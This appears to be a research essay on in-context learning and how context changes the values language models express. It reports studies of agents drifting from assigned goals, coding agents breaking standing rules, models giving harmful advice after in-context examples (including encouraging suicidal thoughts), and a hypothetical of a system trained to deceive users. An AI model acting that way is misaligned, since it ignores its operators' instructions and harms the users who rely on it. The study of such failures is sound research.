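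These figures understate the models' ability, because a solution had to meet every criterion for its task, and tasks had about 17 criteria on average. There is no human score for comparison, and the models date from 2025. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, which lets it write more before answering, increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. If too few serial steps had been the main obstacle, and writing removed it, the gain would probably have been larger. However, many failures came from overlooking an instruction, which extra steps may not fix.

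### Learning a game by playing it

An apprentice also learns by acting and watching what happens. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out.

By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. In one of its runs, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

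The score depended heavily on what the model could keep from one move to the next. In the standard setting, it kept only the notes it wrote. In the other setting, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
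| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its earlier work preserved, Astra did nearly as well at the lowest effort settings as at the highest. In an older comparison, on the leaderboard of Continual Learning Bench, published by Snorkel AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with plain in-context learning and 0.132 with a notepad. Both results suggest that models learn more from their full experience than from their own summaries of it.

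Astra's notes are good evidence for the reply to Byrnes. The model invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans, and used it in later moves. It had worked out rules that it could not have known in advance, and writing them down let it build on them. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, use only basic ideas that people already have, and take a person minutes to learn, rather than the months needed for linear algebra.

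The board game *Earthborne Rangers* takes longer to learn. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastery can take dozens. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played up to 30 times without improving and scored far below an expert who had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. A player's cards also serve as health and remaining time, so good players avoid losing them. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and random play lost 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, even though most of their playthroughs were only for practice.

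Newer models do improve with practice, and leading ones now score above the median person on average. Epoch AI's comparison used 13 people, who could spend up to 60 hours on the game. GPT-6 Astra also found how to use one card to bypass many of the game's difficulties. Earlier models had used the card but had not found this trick, though the best human player had. Epoch AI then banned it to measure broader learning.

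Newer models may also start out better, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large gain from practice. Going from 10 to 18 playthroughs had little effect, whereas an apprentice would normally keep improving. Epoch AI stopped running the longer series in September, so models released since then might do better. An outside audit in July found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them, which may explain the plateau.

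### Learning on the job

Patel complains that models lack this kind of improvement where it matters most. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his show. Language models did a mediocre job of tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he found no way to make them improve over time. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste.

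Dwarkesh Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

Patel did see learning within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions improved. But the model lost what it had learned when the session ended, and summaries preserved it badly. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had made with Patel because the summary had left out the reason for it. The gap between Astra's two settings suggests he was right about summaries, at least when the model writes them itself.

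The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that models' learning differs from human learning in degree. In his view, people learn a job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but both abilities are improving. He also thought other weaknesses held models back more in most work.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that employers value people because they don't need a training run for every small judgement, and every job involves many such judgements, which change from day to day. He expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

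In Patel's February 2026 interview, Amodei argued that models might not need to learn as employees do. A new programmer may take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. Most of what an editor knows about an audience is not written down.

Amodei compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but considered it somewhat weaker and shorter-term. A context of a million words would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought in-context learning and the broad knowledge in the weights might together be enough for models to do most work at the level of experts, though he wasn't certain. He also expected longer contexts and saw no obstacle in principle to them. Developers have to train models at the greater length and find enough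 memory for the cache.

The size of the cache is a large practical obstacle. Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 10 to 100 million tokens. At 320 kilobytes per token, the figure for the Llama 3 model in his earlier example, 100 million tokens would need about 33 terabytes for a single worker. More compact designs can reduce this. But a larger cache would still not give the model what an editor learns by trying something and seeing how viewers respond. To learn that, the model needs to do the job for months, receive the results and draw the right lessons from them. The board game example suggests that models have only begun to be able to draw the right lessons.

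### New proofs and new concepts

Byrnes supported his prediction by observing that language models had not found useful new ways of thinking about mathematics, and tended to fall back on familiar ideas when the work became innovative. The results of autumn 2026 make that harder to defend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says the model helped solve long-standing open problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about matrices that had been open since the 1970s. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

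These problems belong to linear algebra or build on it, so they are almost the opposite of Byrnes's test. During training, the models had seen the definitions, the standard methods and decades of partial results. Byrnes has similarly argued that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's work on an unfamiliar programming project by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. A five-page counterexample can likewise be highly original in how it combines known concepts.

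The proofs do count against the broader idea that a model can't build on its own work within a context. In a long proof, the model can use an early result as a premise later without proving it again. This is the kind of accumulation that the reply to Byrnes relies on. But a lemma stated in familiar terms is much easier to reuse than an unfamiliar concept. A more telling test would be to count how many levels deep a proof's new definitions depend on one another. One or two levels would be compatible with Byrnes's view, while ten levels built within one context would be strong evidence against it.

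### The experiment with withheld data

Byrnes's own experiment would come closest to deciding the matter. Developers would need a model that is otherwise as capable as current ones, because a weak model might fail for unrelated reasons. Removing linear algebra from the training data would also remove much material on physics, statistics and computing, which use it heavily. Comparing the model with a second one, trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, would show how much harm comes from losing that much text. Testing the first model without the textbooks would show whether it had still learned any linear algebra in training. Training its weights on the same textbooks would show whether it could learn the subject that way if it failed to learn it in context.

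The questions should vary in how many new concepts build on one another. If Byrnes is right, accuracy should collapse beyond a certain depth, and letting the model write more before answering should barely change that depth. If the reply is right, a model that can write explanations for itself should reach much greater depths than one that must answer immediately.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The nearest attempt used talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, from a few example programs in the context. Given 100 attempts at each problem, they solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, but their performance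 improved slowly with model size.

Every correct solution was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood the idea of an inverse.

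Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, notes that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and concludes that talkie can't, "not really". That fits Byrnes's prediction, but the test was much harsher than his. The models were given a handful of programs and no textbook, and talkie's context window is no larger than GPT-3's. Errors in scanned books had also made its training less efficient. Talkie was also not completely separated from later knowledge, since it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

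Levine and colleagues were planning a model at the level of GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for one at the level of the original ChatGPT. With a context window long enough for a programming textbook, such a model could take a version of Byrnes's test. They also mention a harder challenge from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to see whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Failing that challenge would be weak evidence about learning in context, since almost everyone who learns relativity does so from a teacher or a book.

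## How far can context change the values a model expresses?

If context affects a model as a lifetime of learning affects a person, it should be able to change what the model favours as well as what it can do. Researchers have tested this on expressed values, which are the preferences a model states or shows through its choices when measured in a given context. Operative values, which guide the model's choices across situations, are harder to measure and can stay the same when expressed values change.

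Context can install a value, override one or erode one. A system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions at the start of a context, can install a goal by telling the model, for example, to run an investment fund so as to cut carbon emissions. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the model's answers or actions with and without the prompt. An instruction overrides a goal or a trained value when the two conflict and the model follows the instruction. Researchers measure how often the model does this when there is a conflict. Context erodes a goal when the model's behaviour moves away from it as the context grows, even though nobody has told the model to give it up. To detect erosion, researchers have to measure the model repeatedly over a long run and compare it with a run without the pressure being tested.

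### Debate, persuasion and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same questions before and after one of four tasks. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. These two tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the other two tasks, the model either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research on the web, and the questions were 51 survey items on political subjects such as gun control.

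To measure a model's beliefs, the researchers had it choose between two opposing statements and, separately, pick a tool or action for a task in which each option implied a position. For example, a supporter of veganism would be expected to book a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated belief changed, then the percentage in which the action changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments that supplied information.

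| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
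| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, but the two models changed their actions equally often. Measuring only stated opinions would therefore have underestimated the debate's effect on Claude. When Geng and colleagues varied the persuasion from two rounds to ten, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. The persuader's technique affected the two models' stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on their actions.

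After models read a political text, their stated beliefs moved towards its politics. Most models had started with mainly progressive answers, so conservative texts could move them further. The shift from conservative texts generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while the shift from progressive texts came early or not at all. Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did, probably because the research agent saved short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

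These percentages come from contested cases, because the researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. Some of the shifts may have been towards caution, since Claude often refused such requests and could persuade its partner that they were harmful. Some answers would also have changed by chance. A model that gives one of two answers 80% of the time will give different answers to 32% of repeated questions, even with no text in between. The shift rates include these chance changes, which matter most for the smaller figures. But chance can't explain why the answers moved in the direction of the text.

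A switch between two options can also come from a modest change in confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after debate, and Claude moved 19. A model that moved 20 points, from 60 to 40, would count as having reversed its belief, while one that moved 40 points, from 95 to 55, would not.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch to it.

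Let φ_b be the share of its available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, and φ_e the share in a run with pressure. The drift score is

GD = φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. A second score measures the failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. Emails caused the most drift when they appealed to qualities that developers train into assistants, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners.

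Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. In some runs, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it had bought earlier.

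Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for this drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift was usually much lower, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with a nonsense sentence, its later performance got worse as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour, much as they would continue a list of worked examples. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it remains tentative. The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of their real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted more when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. But these changes were usually not statistically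 significant, and a large gap between the two models remained.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a different score. If A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget, then the drift at step t is

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 (A_t − B_t) / T_t.

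The score is 0 if all the money fits the goal and 1 if the whole budget is invested and none of it fits. The score is based on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0, whereas Arike and colleagues' score adds up investments over the whole run.

Under direct pressure to abandon profit, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed close to zero drift for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the history included 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original one.

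Some of this drift looks more like an unfinished correction than a new goal. In the harder version, most models recognised that they should now maximise profit. They put each new budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. If those old stocks make up 60% of the portfolio, the drift score is 0.6 even though every recent purchase was right. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the entire budget, including current holdings.

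A model's own history could have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt to request low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched.

How well a model stuck to its system prompt over a conflicting user request was a poor guide to how well it resisted gradual drift. In a separate test, the system prompt asked for profit and the next user message asked for low emissions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had readily continued another agent's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, although it had resisted pressure from news and emails.

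The effect of an inherited history also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. After taking over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. Sorting patients is simpler than managing a portfolio, and each run used only one pair of goals, so it isn't clear which difference between the tasks mattered.

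### When trained values win

When a model drifts away from an instruction, it can also be returning to values from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. They put arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule put efficiency before security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule put security first, comments in favour of efficiency had little effect.

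GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry with privacy. They abandoned a rule to keep users' personal data in full in response to comments about privacy risks, but rarely dropped privacy protections in response to comments in favor of complete data. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite asymmetry. If context alone determined what the agents valued, equally strong comments should have worked equally well in both directions. But the comments may not have been equally strong, since it is hard to make an argument for convenience as forceful as a warning about legal penalties.

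Values set by a prompt can fade easily. In *Model vs. User* (2026), the prompt steered an assistant towards one value while the user's side of the conversation pulled towards another. When the two values were self-direction and security, the assistant's value prevailed on average in all three models, but in two of them this average came from a strong start that faded well before the end. *DIAL* (2026) also reports that an instruction given once loses influence over a conversation. Its steering method held up much better over ten turns after training on longer contexts, so some of the fading comes from how developers train models.

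### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. At each turn t they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. The difference, D_t, is a KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next as

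D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b D_t.

If b is negative, divergence tends to shrink when it is above D* = −a/b and grow when it is below. In a rewriting task with increasingly awkward requests about style, the fit for Llama 3.1 8B gave a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, so D* is about 20.4. When the researchers restated the original instructions during the conversation, the estimate of D* fell to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

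In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns helped more consistently. They lowered the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the user's goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

The evidence for a force that pulls the model back is weaker than the equation makes it appear. With b = −1, the equation becomes D_{t+1} = a, so the next divergence doesn't depend on the current one. The fitted values of b for the 70B model are very close to −1. Its divergence seems to have varied around a constant level, which supports the claim that drift didn't accumulate but isn't evidence of a correction. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44, which would make the divergence swing more and more widely instead of settling. The rewriting task had only eight turns, too few to estimate such an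 equation reliably.

Dongre and colleagues measured style and adherence to a user's goal, not moral or political values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tested values more directly by having models play people with given value profiles in a series of conversations. Few personas moved far from the position they showed in their first two conversations. The highest rate of drift was 6.4%, for the small model Gemma-4-E4B. The personas talked with one another but did not face the organised persuasion that Geng and colleagues used, which may explain much of the difference in results.

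### From bad examples to broadly bad answers

The most worrying shifts are those that spread beyond the subject of the context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model on examples of bad behavior in one narrow area can make it misbehave broadly. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the context can do this too, without any change to the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated when examples in the context have this effect. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions answered with reckless financial advice, followed by a question from a set of 64, most of which were unrelated to money.

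Gemini gave a misaligned answer 30.6% of the time. After similar advice on extreme sports, the rate was 32.3%. When someone wrote that they felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Human raters who didn't know which condition each answer came from found similar rates.

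The same reckless advice had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as excerpts from documents, with rates of 0.6% and 0.8%. The model had to read bad behaviour and also treat it as something to continue. When told to continue in the style of the documents, Gemini gave bad answers to more than half of the unrelated questions if the documents were harmful, and to none if they were safe.

Models differed widely in how often they gave misaligned answers. Grok 4.1 did so 10.9% of the time after the financial examples and 12.5% of the time after examples that stated false beliefs, compared with 1.6% and 6.2% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from these three. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would give none in a sample of that size about one time in five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus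 4.8 are the newest models in the experiments on drift and bad examples, and both are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Using more than four examples did not raise Gemini's rate of misaligned answers much, and with the financial advice the rate eventually fell. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers among those coherent enough to score.

| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
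|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

With the financial advice, long prompts led to more refusals, perhaps because they made the pattern easier to recognise as harmful. Each row comes from a single set of examples, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the decline. Either way, two examples of the financial advice were enough to produce the effect and another 62 mostly undid it, unlike the gradual corruption of a person by bad company.

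### Changed values or something else?

A model can change its answer without changing its values. Someone who changes their mind about gun control after reading a good book may still want the same things, such as fewer deaths, and have learned something about how to achieve them. Suppose a model is 60% confident in a position, or odds of 3 to 2, and then reads an argument that it would be twice as likely to encounter if the position were wrong. The odds fall to 3 to 4, and its confidence falls to 43%. A reasonable update on fairly weak evidence has changed its stated answer.

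Geng and colleagues tested whether information was responsible for the shifts after reading by removing the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4's answers still changed in 83% to 90% of cases on a selection of conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed 90% of the answers. The information was therefore enough to produce the shift, and a long political book probably repeats its case in many sentences that a similarity search would miss.

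There are better reasons to doubt that models update as an ideal reasoner would. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models judging court cases convicted more often when the prosecution shaped the evidence than when the defence did, though a careful judge would allow for which side had shaped it. This happened even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Claude Opus wrote arguments meant to change the verdicts of models acting as judges. On one task, the arguments changed the verdict 99.5% of the time when the judge was the same model, and 42.6% of the time for the other judges. The strength of the evidence can't explain that gap, because the gap depends on which model is judging.

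Another possible explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *BASIL* (2025) separates it from updating by estimating how far an answer moves beyond what the new information justifies. In practice the two are hard to separate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that methods for reducing sycophancy also make models less responsive to context, even when they ought to change their answers. Sycophancy explains the debate results better than the reading results, since nobody expressed an opinion in the reading. It also doesn't explain why a trading agent would continue a predecessor's losing strategy against its own instructions.

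That behaviour looks more like copying. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this tendency can be strong in a small model. Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of a set of factual questions correctly with no added text, but only 22.4% when a false statement came first. Its accuracy fell even when the added text was its own earlier answer. Simple copying can't explain Gemini's advice to the lonely emigrant, however, because nothing in the financial examples resembled it. The model must have learned something more general from them, such as recklessness.

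Role-play explains this case best. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, and examples of reckless advice are evidence that the current text has a reckless author. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, describing a misaligned character without giving any examples led to bad answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the financial examples. This explanation may not extend to misalignment from fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that such misalignment behaves differently from a prompted persona.

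Measurements inside models also suggest that context can change what they express. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's activations could represent a claim related to the conversation as factual at the start and non-factual by the end, while general knowledge mostly stayed the same. Similarly, an actor who plays a flat-earther still knows the rest of geography. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that even the ordinary assistant is a loosely specified character. If so, a long conversation could easily change how the model fills in the unspecified parts.

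The perspective a model is asked to take also affects how persuadable it appears. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models read real arguments and judged whether they would change someone's mind. All eight reported more resistance when judging as an outside observer than when answering as the person being persuaded. A settled change of belief should depend less on the role the model takes.

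A role can do as much damage as a value while it lasts, because it determines which trades the model makes and what code it writes. But a role is easier to end. When Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero, even though the user's message, including its instruction to continue the pattern, was identical. A person's convictions, formed over years, seldom disappear because of one sentence about where they came from.

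## Are the values that guide a model in its weights or in its context?

A system message stopped Gemini from giving reckless advice without changing its weights. Whether its values changed depends on whether the values that guide a model are in its weights or in its context, and researchers disagree about that.

One position is that training stores values in the weights, and a context can only bring them out or hide them. In the extreme version, the model is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the mask of a friendly assistant only to serve its own goals. A milder version underlies character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that traits learned deeply enough become the model's default behaviour rather than a part it plays.

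Others think the weights store many possible characters, one of which is then selected. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a language model as a simulator with no authentic voice of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea. It argues that to predict text by and about many kinds of people, a model has to represent their beliefs and goals. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, though contexts can still bring out others. In the most extreme version of this view, only the characters have goals, and the model itself has no more of them than the laws of physics do.

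Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or learn to switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though none of its characters is lying.

The third position extends the evolution mapping from knowledge to values. The weights would store a way of forming values from experience, and the values would form in context, as a person's loyalties form during life. Buckman's view implies this position, but his essay is about learning and he does not argue for it.

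### Two models that differ only under pressure

Whichever position is right, a model's behaviour depends on its weights θ and its context c together:

P(honest choice) = f(θ, c).

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each face a set of choices between telling the truth and telling a convenient lie, first in a neutral context and then in one where telling the truth would prevent them from achieving their assigned goal.

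| Invented model | Neutral context | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% honest | 80% honest |
| B | 90% honest | 30% honest |

Both models get the same two contexts, so the difference between them must lie in their weights. The difference appears only under pressure, so an evaluator who used only neutral prompts would find the models equally honest. An average over ordinary use could also hide the difference. If 5% of situations involve pressure, A is honest 89.5% of the time overall and B 87%.

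B's dishonesty can't be divided into a share from its weights and a share from its context, because the effect of pressure depends on the weights. Pressure lowers B's honesty by 60 percentage points but A's by only 10. Either replacing B's weights with A's or removing the pressure would prevent most of B's lies.

The example also shows that the weights determine both the starting odds of each character and how strongly a context counts for or against it. Both models start at odds of 9 to 1 for honesty, but pressure reduces A's odds to 4 to 1, a factor of 2.25, and B's to 3 to 7, a factor of 21. If each context counted as a fixed amount of evidence, the two factors would be the same.

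People's dispositions also become visible only in certain situations. Watching someone buy groceries reveals little about their courage, and two equally polite colleagues may behave very differently when a mistake could get them fired. We still say that one of them was braver or more honest all along. By the same reasoning, model B was less honest than model A before anyone put it under pressure. Models are easier to test than people because the same weights can face the same choice in a thousand contexts without remembering the others, whereas a person taking a second test has already learned from the first.

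### Character that outlasts a role

Maiya and colleagues tested whether trained character is more stable than prompted character. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a constitution, which is a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They trained three small models on answers from a larger model that was following a constitution, and on 12,000 texts in which each trained model reflected on its character or talked to itself.

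When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, whereas the trained models usually stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model continued after the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier for recognising the persona scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 with the full training, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 when the models had learned only from the larger model's answers. A previous answer in a different voice therefore did not easily pull the trained models out of character. But the tests mostly measured manner, such as sarcasm or warmth, and a model can keep its tone while changing what it will do.

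Traces of the default character also remain when a model plays someone else. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models act out characters from 40 stories and compared each model's choices at 3,846 points with the choices it made without the persona. The models followed their personas throughout, but the stories all moved away from the originals in the same direction, becoming flatter and cooler and leaving their tensions unresolved.

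Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference even when predicting the user's words instead of the Assistant's. They gave it an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the model from which Claude was trained gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

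Post-training had thus changed the weights in a way that affects more than the Assistant's replies. A believer in the shoggoth could say that the model itself has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may instead have spread to everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

Values can also be in the weights before they show in behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining designed to instil the values of a desired persona in a model. At the end of pretraining, one such model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the training methods appeared only after post-training.

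### Directions for character

Researchers have looked for character traits inside models much as they found function vectors for tasks. They treat a model's activations for one token at a given layer as a point in space. If a trait corresponds to a direction in that space, they can measure how far the activations lie along it or shift the activations in that direction.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They had three models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a beehive, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour:

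v = (average as Assistant) − (average over roles).

This direction v closely matched the dimension along which the roles varied most. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other end. The order of the roles along that dimension was similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

The direction exists before post-training creates the Assistant. When the researchers steered two models along it at that earlier stage, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that directions for character form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Post-training seems to use representations of characters that the model already has.

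Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns to see how context moves a model on this map. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and philosophical conversations about the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. The models therefore seemed to be responding to the current request more than undergoing a lasting change of character that built up with each turn. This is evidence against the third position, but it is weak because each message also reflects the conversation before it.

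Distance from the Assistant persona made harmful answers more likely, but didn't determine them. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon is much more harmful. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant and encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues prevented such drift by setting a lower limit τ on the model's position. If h is the activation and v has length 1, they replaced h with

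h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

With a lower limit of 5, for example, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, while one at 7 doesn't move. Applying the limit across several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, with no overall loss of ability on the researchers' tests. Because such a simple correction helped, the researchers conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

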